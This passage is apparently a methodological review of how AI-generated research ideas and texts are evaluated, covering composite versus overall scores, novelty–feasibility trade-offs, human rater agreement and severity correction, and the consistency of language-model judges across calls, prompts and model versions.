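The mean of the four dimensions is 5.28 for human ideas and 5.66 for AI ideas, but the reviewers' own overall scores were 4.68 and 4.85. The overall score correlated at 0.854 with excitement, 0.725 with novelty, 0.642 with expected effectiveness and only 0.097 with feasibility.

These correlations explain much of the difference between the mean and the overall score. Feasibility received the highest scores and makes up a quarter of the mean, but it barely correlated with the reviewers' overall scores. Without it, the human ideas average 4.84, close to their overall score of 4.68.

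The AI ideas led by 0.38 points in the mean of all four dimensions but by only 0.17 in the overall score. The correlations don't explain the smaller lead. Feasibility is the only dimension on which the AI ideas trailed, so a score that leaves it out should show a larger lead, as the mean of the other three dimensions does (0.59).

A regression reconstructed from the published correlations gives a similar result. Excitement has about twice the weight of novelty or expected effectiveness, and feasibility has very little. With those weights, the AI ideas should have led by about 0.6 points overall. The reviewers seem to have marked them down for something the four dimensions don't cover. An evaluator who calculated a composite and never asked reviewers for an overall score would have missed this.

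### Do novel ideas get lower feasibility scores?

Researchers often describe novelty and feasibility as a trade-off. Li and colleagues credit the 2024 study with finding that more novelty tends to reduce feasibility. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) plots the ratings of its proposals and concludes that the more novel ones tend to be less feasible, but it gives no coefficient.

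Si and colleagues report a correlation of −0.073 between novelty and feasibility, so novelty accounts for about 0.5% of the variance in feasibility. An idea rated five points higher for novelty would score about 0.4 points lower for feasibility on average. With 298 independent reviews, chance could easily produce a correlation this far from zero. The ratings therefore show at most a weak trade-off.

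A weak correlation between ratings can still conceal a stronger one between the ideas. If raters are assigned to ideas at random, the covariance between novelty scores $N$ and feasibility scores $F$ has three parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(N,F)=\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{systems}}+\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{items}}+\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{raters}}$$

The systems' part is negative if systems whose ideas are more novel on average also have less feasible ideas on average. The items' part is negative if, within a system, the more novel ideas tend to be less feasible. The raters' part depends on how raters use the two scales. It is positive if some raters are more lenient and give higher scores on both, and negative if raters assume that novel ideas are hard to carry out.

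In the 2024 ratings, the systems' part of the correlation is only about −0.015, which comes from the AI ideas' higher novelty and lower feasibility. The other two parts are harder to separate because the reviewers agreed so little. When Yu and colleagues split each idea's reviews into two halves, the halves correlated at 0.26 for novelty and 0.12 for feasibility.

If the reviewers' errors on the two dimensions were unrelated, the correlation between the ideas' underlying novelty and feasibility would be roughly

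$$\frac{-0.073}{\sqrt{0.26\times 0.12}}\approx -0.41$$

This estimate is unreliable because the confidence interval for agreement on feasibility includes zero and errors made by the same reviewer are probably related. But it shows that ratings this noisy could hide a moderate trade-off between novelty and feasibility across ideas.

An evaluator with several raters per item can reduce individual raters' influence on the trade-off between novelty and feasibility by correlating one rater's novelty scores with another rater's feasibility scores. Each rater's leniency or assumptions then affect only one of the two scores. If the trade-off disappears, it came from individual raters. An assumption that all the raters share would still affect the correlation.

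### Trade-offs between methods

Two systems' mean scores can show a trade-off between novelty and feasibility even when the ideas within each system don't. Suppose system A writes one idea that scores 3 for novelty and 7 for feasibility, and another that scores 5 and 9. System B writes one that scores 7 for novelty and 3 for feasibility, and another that scores 9 and 5. Within each system, the more novel idea is also the more feasible one. But A averages 4 for novelty and 8 for feasibility, while B averages 8 and 4.

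Yu and colleagues compared five ways of generating ideas on 40 scientific keywords from LiveIdeaBench, a benchmark for scientific ideas. Base prompts a language model once. The Research Ideation Agent adapts the agent from the 2024 study. Two others are the idea-writing stages of The AI Scientist and its successor, which automate whole research projects. CAR, the paper's own method, builds a graph of concepts from published papers and develops an idea by adding to the graph. Each method ran on two language models, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.2, and three judge models scored the ideas from 1 to 10.

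| Method | Originality, GPT-5.4 | Feasibility, GPT-5.4 | Mean | Originality, GLM-5.2 | Feasibility, GLM-5.2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.38 | 4.38 | 5.38 | 5.60 | 3.76 | 4.68 |
| Research Ideation Agent | 7.16 | 4.37 | 5.77 | 6.45 | 3.40 | 4.93 |
| The AI Scientist | 4.69 | 7.90 | 6.30 | 5.66 | 6.29 | 5.98 |
| The AI Scientist-v2 | 6.13 | 6.02 | 6.08 | 6.29 | 5.39 | 5.84 |
| CAR | 6.75 | 4.97 | 5.86 | 6.89 | 4.59 | 5.74 |

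The AI Scientist has the highest mean with both models, although with GPT-5.4 it is by far the least original method. Across the five methods, originality and feasibility trade off much more clearly with GPT-5.4, where their correlation is −0.94, than with GLM-5.2, where it is −0.25 and the single prompt scores badly on both. Five methods are too few to estimate either correlation precisely.

With GPT-5.4, The AI Scientist has the highest weighted average until originality carries about 57% of the weight. The AI Scientist-v2 leads from there to about 62%, and the Research Ideation Agent leads above that. CAR doesn't come first under any weighting, although no other method dominates it. With GLM-5.2, no other method dominates The AI Scientist-v2, but it never comes first, while CAR leads once originality carries more than 58% of the weight. Some of these leads are smaller than the standard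 errors, so the exact weights at which the lead changes are uncertain.

Part of the trade-off may reflect the kind of research each method proposes. Three people labelled a sample of ideas without knowing which method had produced them. All 24 ideas from the Research Ideation Agent proposed a new technique or system, compared with 5 of the 24 from The AI Scientist, which more often proposed a study or a resource such as a dataset. Studies and resources may be safer projects than untested techniques. The Research Ideation Agent's prompt also asks for unconventional ideas.

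But ideas can be more original without being less feasible. With GPT-5.4, the Research Ideation Agent's ideas score 0.78 points higher for originality than the single prompt's, with almost identical feasibility scores.

The trade-off between novelty and feasibility is weaker across individual ideas than across averages. Yu and colleagues calculated a separate novelty score by having the judges check how much of an idea's method earlier papers had already applied to the same task. Across 2,708 ideas, this score correlated with feasibility at −0.09. Across 14 averages, one for each combination of method and language model, the correlation was −0.24. Averaging removes noise, so we would expect a somewhat stronger correlation across averages even if the underlying relationship were the same at both levels.

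The same judge models scored both novelty and feasibility, so a shared tendency to treat original ideas as difficult could also contribute. There is also reason for caution about the feasibility scores, because CAR's ideas scored lower than those of The AI Scientist-v2 but did better when the same program carried out ideas from both. On eight machine learning tasks, CAR won 75% of its comparisons with the other methods, and The AI Scientist-v2 won 56%. The judges had not rated the ideas used in this test, so it doesn't show that any particular feasibility score was wrong.

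### Turning up novelty in one system

Changing how much one system emphasises novelty is a more direct test, because it avoids differences between unrelated methods. Li and colleagues trained small language models to write research ideas and added a separate control for each of novelty, feasibility and effectiveness. When they increased the weight of the novelty control, the scores moved in opposite directions:

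| Weight of the novelty control | Novelty | Feasibility | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4 | 6.1 | 6.25 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 5.8 | 6.10 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 5.3 | 6.15 |
| 4 | 7.3 | 4.9 | 6.10 |

Novelty rose by 0.9 points and feasibility fell by 1.2, so their mean fell by only 0.15. An evaluator who tracked only the mean would conclude that the control had almost no effect.

The same paper shows that a system can improve on both dimensions. Without any controls, a LLaMA-3-8B model scored 5.4 for novelty and 5.7 for feasibility. With all three controls active and their weights changing from sentence to sentence, it scored 6.2 and 6.4. When human experts rated a smaller sample of ideas, novelty rose from 5.2 to 5.7 and feasibility from 5.7 to 6.4. In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) report that their training method beat earlier systems on novelty, feasibility and effectiveness.

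These results are consistent with each other if each system has a limit on how novel and feasible its ideas can be at once. Near that limit, increasing novelty reduces feasibility, but better training can move the limit and raise both. A negative correlation between systems is therefore most likely when they are similarly capable but have different priorities. If some systems are better overall, novelty and feasibility scores will tend to be positively correlated across systems.

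### Scores before and after the work

Scores for feasibility and expected effectiveness are predictions. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested the original ratings by having 43 researchers carry out ideas from the earlier study. Each researcher chose preferred topics and received a random idea on one of them, without knowing its source. Nineteen ideas came from people and 24 from the agent.

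The researchers had three months and spent an average of 103 hours on the work. They could adjust details such as datasets and baselines but not the core method. Each submitted code and a short paper. Fifty-eight reviewers, who also didn't know the source of the ideas, then wrote 181 reviews.

| Mean score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
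| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Mean of the three | 4.72 | 4.72 | 5.81 | 4.25 |
| Reviewers' overall score | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell by 1.05 points for novelty, 1.76 for excitement, 1.88 for effectiveness and 1.98 overall. The human ideas' scores barely changed on the first three dimensions and fell by 0.63 overall. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more on all four measures. When the three dimensions are averaged, the AI ideas went from 1.09 points ahead of the human ideas to 0.47 behind.

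That reversal is less certain than the larger drop. With each idea as one data point, human and AI ideas did not differ significantly on any measure after execution. Some of the drop may also come from chance in the first ratings. With scores averaged for each idea, AI ideas led by 0.38 points on expected effectiveness in the full 2024 study, but by 1.17 among the ideas that researchers carried out. Part of that larger lead was probably luck, and a second round of ratings would probably shrink it even if nobody had done the research.

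A composite can also miss a change in the overall score. The human ideas' mean on the three dimensions stayed at 4.72 while their overall score fell by 0.63. Reviewers who see code and results can judge new things, such as whether the experiments were sound, which an average of the old dimensions leaves out.

The reviewers didn't rate feasibility again, so the study can't show whether the original feasibility scores were accurate. They rated soundness instead, where the human ideas averaged 5.38 and the AI ideas 4.73. The evidence on feasibility is indirect. Si and colleagues stopped only one project because the idea was too vague to carry out. Researchers spent 94 hours on AI ideas, compared with 113 on human ones. The AI ideas' main weakness was therefore that their results were less impressive than the first reviewers had expected, rather than that people couldn't carry them out. An idea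 can have this weakness even when a high feasibility score raises its composite.

### Profiles of proposals and published papers

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared research proposals from newer language models with papers that people published in 2026. Eleven reviewers rated 96 proposals and 96 papers without knowing which were which. Each document received two reviews, based on a title, an abstract and a structured summary.

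The rubric has no novelty dimension; the closest is contribution, which is rated on the same four-point scale as soundness and presentation. Feasibility is rated on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "easily". For expected success, reviewers chose one of five probability bands, from below 10% to above 70%. Zhong and colleagues averaged the ratings on each dimension, then used the linear rule to rescale the averages to 0–100.

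| Dimension | 2026 papers | Average of six models | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness | 49.8 | 38.5 | 51.0 |
| Presentation | 62.5 | 58.2 | 75.0 |
| Contribution | 54.0 | 45.3 | 63.5 |
| Feasibility | 75.4 | 63.8 | 67.2 |
| Expected success | 70.7 | 50.4 | 61.7 |
| Reviewers' overall rating | 49.5 | 38.5 | 46.9 |

The papers score higher than the average of the six models on every criterion, so no weighting could change that ranking. The gap is 4 points for presentation but 20 for expected success. A single score would hide how much better the proposals' writing was than their planning.

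The comparison with DeepSeek-V4-Flash does depend on how the dimensions are weighted. Its proposals score higher than the papers on soundness, presentation and contribution but lower on feasibility and expected success. A plain mean of all five dimensions puts the proposals ahead, 63.7 to 62.5. Averaging the three quality dimensions and the two about carrying out the work separately, then weighting the two averages equally, puts the papers ahead, 64.2 to 63.8. The reviewers' overall rating also favors the papers. The comparison includes only 16 proposals from the model, so none of these small gaps establishes a winner.

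An overall rating can hide differences on individual criteria, just as a calculated mean does. Zhong and colleagues separated proposals that overlapped with a 2026 paper from those that had no counterpart, and compared each group with the corresponding papers. Both groups trailed the papers by about 11 points in overall rating. But proposals with a counterpart trailed by 8 points in feasibility and 15 in expected success, while those without one trailed by 15 and 26.

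Having no counterpart is only a rough sign of novelty, since a proposal may lack one because it is original or because nobody wanted to pursue a poor idea. AI proposals without a counterpart scored 4.7 points lower for feasibility than those with one, while human papers without a counterpart scored 1.8 points higher, so this comparison doesn't support a general rule that unusual ideas are less feasible. Reviewers also identified 86% of the AI proposals as AI-generated, which may have affected their scores. If they trusted unfamiliar ideas less when they suspected that a model had written them, that distrust would account for some of the feasibility gap.

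## How far do human raters agree?

In a 2024 study, Si and colleagues found that expert reviewers of research ideas agreed only slightly more often than chance. They measured agreement by checking whether one set of reviewers sorted the ideas the same way as another set.

1. They split each idea's reviewers at random into two halves.
2. They ranked the ideas by the first half's scores and kept the top and bottom quarters.
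3. They measured how often the second half's scores put those ideas in the same group.
4. They repeated this for 20 random splits and averaged the results.

The two groups are the same size, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The reviewers reached 56.1%. For comparison, Si and colleagues cite 66.0% from a 2021 experiment on reviewer consistency at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. They calculated 71.9% for about 1,200 papers submitted to another conference, ICLR, in 2024.

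Inexperience and haste are unlikely to explain the disagreement. Of the 79 reviewers, 72 had already reviewed for major AI conferences or journals, and they spent an average of 32 minutes on each review. Si and colleagues think ideas are harder to judge than papers because there are no experimental results to look at. The number of reviewers probably matters too, since each idea had two to four, and half of an idea's reviewers was often just one person.

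Individual scores show the same weak agreement. *Navigating Ideation Space* (2026) reports that two experts rating the same idea's novelty out of 10 gave the same score 19.6% of the time and came within a point of each other 49.1% of the time. Two scores drawn at random from a normal distribution with the same spread would match exactly about 16% of the time and come within a point about 45% of the time.

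### Agreement by dimension

Li and colleagues, whose idea generator has separate controls for novelty, feasibility and effectiveness, asked 15 experts to rate its ideas and those of other systems. Three experts scored each idea without discussing it. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which compares the share of matching pairs of ratings, $P_o$, with the share expected by chance, $P_e$:

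$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

Kappa was 0.70 for feasibility, 0.65 for effectiveness and 0.41 for novelty. Li and colleagues suggest that novelty is intrinsically harder to judge. In the 2024 ratings, however, the two halves of the reviewers agreed more closely on novelty than on feasibility.

One possible reason is that the ideas in the 2024 study differed little in feasibility. Si and colleagues limited the topics to prompting methods for language models, partly so that other researchers could carry out the ideas with little hardware. If nearly every idea is feasible, agreement will be low for the same reason that the ICC drops when items receive similar scores.

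Kappa values from different studies are also hard to compare because the sets of items differ. Kappa calculated from the exact matches on novelty in the 2024 ratings is only about 0.05, compared with the 0.41 that Li and colleagues found. Their set included ideas from weaker models, which may have made differences between ideas easier to see.

People agree much more about short sentences. Vaugrante and Hagendorff report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86 for sentiment, with 10 raters per sentence, and 0.68 for toxicity, with 15. They attribute the lower value to the subjectivity of toxicity. The choice of items raised both values, because they had a language model write sentences at varying levels of sentiment or toxicity.

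### Crowd workers and English teachers

Low agreement can also come from raters who don't read carefully or who haven't settled on a standard. *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska et al., 2021) compared workers from Amazon's crowdsourcing platform with three English teachers. Both groups rated short stories from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, relevance to a prompt and likability. People wrote 200 of the stories, and GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, wrote another 200 for the same prompts. GPT-2's stories often strayed from the prompt, so the researchers expected careful readers to prefer the human ones.

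| Raters | Stories | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, one story at a time | Human | 4.00 | 4.11 | 3.71 | 3.37 |
| Workers, one story at a time | GPT-2 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 3.44 | 3.42 |
| Workers, both stories together | Human | 3.83 | 3.83 | 3.49 | 3.48 |
| Workers, both stories together | GPT-2 | 3.82 | 3.39 | 2.70 | 2.99 |
| Teachers, one story at a time | Human | 4.50 | 4.38 | 3.82 | 3.69 |
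| Teachers, one story at a time | GPT-2 | 4.56 | 3.73 | 2.54 | 2.96 |

When workers saw one story at a time, they rated the human stories slightly higher than GPT-2's on coherence and relevance, but the lead varied by day. The researchers had the human stories rated on three days, with new workers each time. On the second day, coherence fell to 3.92 and grammar to 3.86, below GPT-2's grammar score. On the third, relevance fell to 3.46, almost the same as GPT-2's. An evaluator who ran the task only once could have reached a different conclusion depending on the day.

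When workers saw a human story beside GPT-2's, the lead of the human stories grew to 0.44 points for coherence, 0.79 for relevance and 0.49 for likability, mostly because GPT-2's scores fell. Karpinska and colleagues think that workers who see only incoherent stories become more generous. The same workers also rated both kinds of story, so differences in severity between groups could no longer hide the gap.

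The teachers found larger gaps between the human and GPT-2 stories without seeing them together. They rated all the human stories first and GPT-2's a week later, so again the same people judged both. They said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard, whereas most workers rated only one or two. Many workers also rushed. Excluding those who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a story removed about 42% of the ratings on average.

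However, the teachers' agreement with one another was often low. Their alpha for GPT-2's stories was 0.54 for relevance, 0.17 for coherence and 0.00 for grammar. Alpha was zero for grammar partly because most stories got similar scores, a 4 or a 5. The coherence result for the whole set was still clear despite low agreement on single stories, because each mean covered 600 ratings.

### How many raters are enough?

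Averaging makes a score more reliable because raters' independent errors partly cancel out. If the items' true scores have a variance of $V$ and each rating adds an independent error with a variance of $E$, the reliability of a single rating is

$$r_1=\frac{V}{V+E}$$

The mean of $k$ ratings has the same true variance, but its error variance is only $E/k$. Replacing $E$ with $E/k$ and writing the result in terms of $r_1$ gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

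$$r_k=\frac{k\,r_1}{1+(k-1)\,r_1}$$

With a single-rater reliability of 0.30, three raters give 0.9 / 1.6, or 0.56. Nine give 0.79, so a panel needs ten to reach 0.80. Each extra rater adds less than the one before:

| Raters per item | Reliability of the mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 0.90 |

If alpha is treated as the reliability of one rater, the formula gives a reliability of 0.98 for the mean of 10 sentiment ratings. It gives 0.97 for the mean of 15 toxicity ratings, where the larger panel nearly makes up for the weaker agreement between raters.

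Yu and colleagues applied the formula to the 2024 novelty ratings. A correlation of 0.26 between the two halves implies a reliability of about 0.42 for all of an idea's reviewers together, with a confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.61. Each idea had about 2.3 reviewers on average, and reaching a reliability of 0.80 would take roughly 13 per idea, far more than most studies of research ideas can afford.

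Even this may be too optimistic, because the formula assumes independent errors, and a rater who scores many items carries the same habits from one to the next. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured how much this dependence matters by resampling real ratings. They simulated one system that matched the human ratings and a copy with 30% of its responses randomly changed, then tested whether the difference was significant.

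One of Pandita and colleagues' datasets contains social media comments that people rated in batches of 20. When the simulation drew raters separately for each comment, 500 ratings were enough to detect the difference in accuracy. When it kept each batch's raters together, as in the real data, it took 2,500 ratings. The researchers recommend more raters per item than the usual three to five.

The best way to divide a fixed number of ratings between comments and raters depends on what the evaluator measures. Accuracy uses only the most common label for each comment. In the batched simulation, the successful test of accuracy that needed the fewest ratings had many comments with one rater each. Tests of how well a system reproduced the whole distribution of ratings needed 10 to 40 raters per comment.

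### What a panel's mean conceals

A reliable mean is a good estimate of the average opinion, but it may not match any rater's opinion. If five raters give a text a 1 and five give it a 5, the mean is 3, the same as if all ten had given it a 3.

Pan and colleagues measured how well other people's scores predict one person's choice. They used MultiPref, a dataset in which four people each compare the same two responses for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and also make an overall choice. For each person, they applied the dominance rule from TradeoffBench first to that person's own scores and then to the average scores of the other three.

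In 2,707 comparisons, the person chose an overall winner and the rule also picked one, both from the person's own scores and from the others' average scores. The rule contradicted the person's choice 16 times (0.6%) with the person's own scores and 780 times (28.8%) with the others' average. The rule and the person's choice were the same in both cases, so the difference came entirely from whose scores the researchers used.

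In a separate test on 2,175 comparisons, using the scores of just one other rater raised disagreement by 29.4 percentage points, so averaging itself wasn't the cause. The result was also widespread. Of the 80 raters, 73 had fewer contradictions with their own scores than with other people's, and the other seven had equal numbers.

The 0.6% may make people's own scores look too good, because someone who has already decided on a winner may score the criteria to match. But using a panel's mean to choose a text for a particular reader is risky, because in 28.8% of these comparisons the response that dominated on the panel's averages was the one the person had rejected.

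### Correcting human ratings for severity

Differences in severity account for some of the disagreement. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied the many-facet Rasch model to OpenAI's published ratings of news article summaries. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries from 19 sources, including human writers and several kinds of language model. They used a 1-to-7 scale for factual accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality.

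When two raters scored the same summary, weighted kappa ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy. These values are low partly because the raters gave so many 7s. They chose the same accuracy score 68.5% of the time.

The model estimated each rater's severity and how much of the scale the rater used. Three raters were fairly strict and three were lenient. One of the strict raters also tended to give scores near the middle of the scale.

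The correction changed which model came first. On the raw means, T5, an older Google model, ranked first, followed by a model trained on human-written summaries and then one trained with human feedback. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback ranked above T5 and the human writers. Models with no training in summarisation stayed near the bottom. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish say some models' raw scores were too low because unusually harsh raters had scored them.

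A change this large is surprising, since most raters scored all 19 summaries of any article they worked on, so their severity should have affected every system about equally. Some of the change could come from adjusting for raters who avoid the ends of the scale. It could also arise because Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a separate model to each system, having been unable to estimate a single model for all of them. Separate models don't necessarily share a zero point, so a higher corrected score for one system may not mean that its summaries are better. They describe the work as a proof of concept, and it is better evidence that raters differ than that the new ranking is right.

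Applying a single severity correction to each rater also assumes that the rater is equally strict with everything. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that this may be unrealistic, and that models usually ignore the order in which raters see the items. In the summary data, the same rater's estimated severity varied from system to system. If someone is strict only with text that sounds machine-written, subtracting their average severity leaves part of that bias in place.

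### Error and differences in values

The Spearman–Brown formula treats all variation that raters don't share as error, though some of it reflects stable opinions. An evaluator can separate stable opinion from error by having people rate the same items twice. If all the scores have the same variance, and one rater's two sets of scores correlate at 0.6 while the scores of two different raters correlate at 0.3, then about 30% of the variance is common to all raters and another 30% is particular to each rater but stable. The remaining 40% changes from one occasion to the next, and is the only part that is clearly error. The stable differences between raters could come from different values or from different readings of the rubric, and discussion can help to tell which.

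Karpinska and colleagues had two of the teachers meet to discuss 60 of the stories they had disagreed on most. The teachers first rated the stories again without seeing their earlier scores. In about 20% of cases, one of them contradicted their own earlier rating, which they attributed to lapses of judgement. Some disagreements arose because one teacher lacked background knowledge that the story required. Others arose from a gap in the instructions. One teacher marked slang down as ungrammatical, while the other accepted it because it suited the prompt. After discussion, they agreed on 80% of the stories. The remaining disagreements were due to differences in how strict the teachers were.

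A clearer rubric can remove much of the disagreement about what a score means. For *LitPivot* (2026), a tool that helps researchers develop ideas from the literature, two experts rated how well ideas were grounded in earlier work. Their alpha rose from 0.39 to 0.80 after three rounds of discussion and changes to the guidelines, which took about 140 minutes in total. Because the experts worked out their standard together, the higher figure doesn't show how well a third person would agree with them after reading only the guidelines.

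Discussion is less appropriate for questions of taste or values. Karpinska and colleagues left likability out of the teachers' meeting because it is subjective. The teachers' alpha for likability was about zero for both kinds of story, but two people can enjoy different stories without either being wrong. Pressing raters to agree would raise alpha and lose information about who likes what.

Correcting for severity can lose the same kind of information. *VetScore* (2026), a method for checking answers to veterinary questions, uses a Rasch model to combine people's ratings of how harmful a claim could be, and interprets a rater's severity as sensitivity to harm. In the hate speech data that Sachdeva and Boudol analysed, severity is a rater's threshold for calling a comment hateful. Removing these differences is reasonable for ranking comments by how hateful they are. It is harder to justify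 when a platform uses a cut-off to decide which comments to delete, because using the corrected scores then means applying an average threshold to people who disagree about where it should be.

In what Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues call the perspectivist approach, researchers model differences between raters as viewpoints and don't try to reduce them to a consensus. This requires individual ratings, with an ID for each rater that stays the same across items. Pandita and colleagues note that researchers commonly merge the ratings before they release a dataset, and that few datasets have both many ratings per item and such IDs. With only the merged scores, nobody can later check whether a 3 came from raters who all found a text mediocre or from two groups who wanted different things.

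## How consistent are judge models with themselves, each other and people?

A judge model that gives a text the same score twice may still disagree with other judge models, and even models that agree closely with each other may disagree with people. Sunkavalli measured all three kinds of consistency in his essay audit of August 2026. Twelve judge models from four developers scored 977 practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian school exam, and eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays. The audit took about 110,000 calls and cost about $460.

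Sunkavalli pre-registered the audit, fixing the hypotheses and the rules for testing them before collecting the data. An ENEM essay earns up to 200 points on each of five dimensions, for a total between 0 and 1,000. The human scores for these essays come from a website that corrects practice essays, and nobody knows how reliable those scores are. Two trained raters scored each English essay.

### Repeated calls to one judge

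The variance of the ENEM scores has four main sources. The last column shows the standard deviation that each would produce alone.

| Source | Share of variance | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between essays | 60.2% | 121 |
| Differences in judges' severity | 16.7% | 64 |
| Judges' reactions to particular essays and topics | 15.4% | 61 |
| Differences between repeated calls | 7.8% | 43 |

Repeated calls to the same judge contribute the least variation in scores. Nine of the twelve judges reached a reliability of 0.80 with a single call, and the other three needed two. The temperature of 0.7 caused 38% to 100% of the variation between calls, depending on the judge.

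Averaging several calls reduces only the last source in the table. If an evaluator picks one of these judges at random and averages $k$ calls, the result typically differs from the average of all judges by

$$\sqrt{64^2+61^2+\frac{43^2}{k}}$$

That is 98 points with one call, 92 with three and 88 with an unlimited number.

Even with more calls, the judges didn't reach human accuracy on most sets of essays. Sunkavalli compared each judge's error on four sets of English essays with the typical gap between the two trained raters. On three sets, even the best judge's error was 33% to 88% larger than that gap. On the fourth, it was slightly smaller, at 2.63 points against 2.74.

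Repeated scores can be even more consistent when the rubric describes the behavior that earns each score. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests which of two conflicting values an AI agent favors during a task. The judge reads a record of the agent's actions and answers a series of narrow questions with a 0, 1 or 2, using a description of each score written for that question. When the researchers ran the judge five times on the same records, all five scores matched on 94.8% of the questions.

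### New wording and new versions

Evaluators rarely rerun the same judge with exactly the same prompt. Sunkavalli had the judges score some of the essays again with a reworded rubric. In Portuguese, the order of the judges from strictest to most lenient hardly changed, with a Kendall's tau of 0.89. In English, tau was only 0.56, so about 22% of the pairs of judges switched order. Asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones made some judges stricter, by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores, and others more lenient, by up to 0.41.

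New versions of a model caused larger changes. The audit included five pairs of older and newer models:

| Older and newer model | Change in mean score | Weighted kappa with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.32 to 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.36 to 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.36 to 0.35 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.18 to 0.33 |
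| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.38 to 0.38 |

All five changes in mean score were larger than chance could explain. They don't follow a pattern, since one Sonnet update raised the scores and the next lowered them by three times as much. A drop of 133 points is 13% of the scale, or 0.53 points on a scale from 1 to 5. An evaluator who scored one system before the update and a rival after it could mistake the drop for a difference in quality.

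Agreement with human scores clearly changed in four of the five pairs, contrary to Sunkavalli's prediction that updates would change severity but not agreement. An evaluator who tracks weighted kappa therefore has some chance of noticing an update, but kappa doesn't show whether the new version is stricter or more lenient. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions shows the direction, and in simulations this check detected four of the five changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point change between the Opus models required about 100 essays.

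All the models ran on one hosting platform, so a change in how the platform served a model could have contributed to these shifts. The platform also withdrew Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the audit, which is why only eleven judges scored the English essays. An evaluator who depends on a hosted judge may be unable to repeat an old evaluation.

### Differences in severity between judges

On the ENEM essays, the most lenient judge scored an average of 30 points above the human scores, and the strictest scored an average of 189 points below them. The 219-point gap between the two judges is an average of about 44 points for each of the five dimensions, which is more than one 40-point scoring step. The table shows seven of the judges. The last column gives the average gap from the trained raters on the English essays, as a percentage of the score range.

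| Judge | Gap from human scores, ENEM | Correlation with human scores, ENEM | Gap from human scores, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | −19.1% |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | −11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | −21.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −137 | 0.52 | −31.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | −17.8% |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 | −21.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | −18.4% |

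All twelve judges' correlations with human scores lie between 0.47 and 0.56. Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have almost the same correlation, although their mean scores are 219 points apart.

Trained people differ far less than the judges do. On each set of English essays, the two human raters' means differed by at most 1% of the score range, while the judges' means spanned 15% to 33% of it. Comparing eleven judges with two people exaggerates the contrast, because the extremes of a larger group lie further apart. Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, and the judges' standard deviation was still 8 to 15 times as large as the human raters'.

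A judge's severity also depends on the kind of text it scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the strictest judge of the ENEM essays but only the sixth strictest of eleven on the English ones. A severity correction based on one kind of text can therefore be wrong for another.

A constant gap in severity cancels out if one judge scores every system, and it also seems to matter little for choosing a judge. Sunkavalli tested whether removing each judge's average gap would change how the judges ranked by agreement with human scores. Sixteen pairs of judges traded places, but the largest reversal was 0.029 in weighted kappa, and chance alone could have produced reversals of up to 0.107. The test was too weak to rule out smaller effects. Sunkavalli also found no convincing evidence that judges show more halo than trained people.

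### Same ranking, different conclusions

Judges can differ in ways that don't cancel out. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) measured whether chatbots encourage users to become emotionally attached to them. A language model played users who grew steadily more attached or, in control conversations, users who did not. Two judges, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2, scored every reply from eight chatbots on seven signs of encouragement. A score of 0 means the reply sets a boundary, 1 means it is neutral, and 2 or 3 means it encourages attachment.

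The judges ranked the eight chatbots almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.98. But Claude gave a score of 0 to 52.4% of replies, while GPT-5.2 gave a 0 to only 8.9%. In the control conversations, Claude gave a mean score of 0.29 and GPT-5.2 gave a mean of 1.21.

The choice of judge affected the answer to the main question, whether pressure from the user makes a chatbot more encouraging. Singh and colleagues ran 24 tests, one for each combination of chatbot and kind of pressure, comparing scores under pressure with scores in the control conversations. Scores rose significantly in 22 tests when Claude was the judge and in 12 when GPT-5.2 was. In seven tests, one judge's scores rose under pressure while the other's fell.

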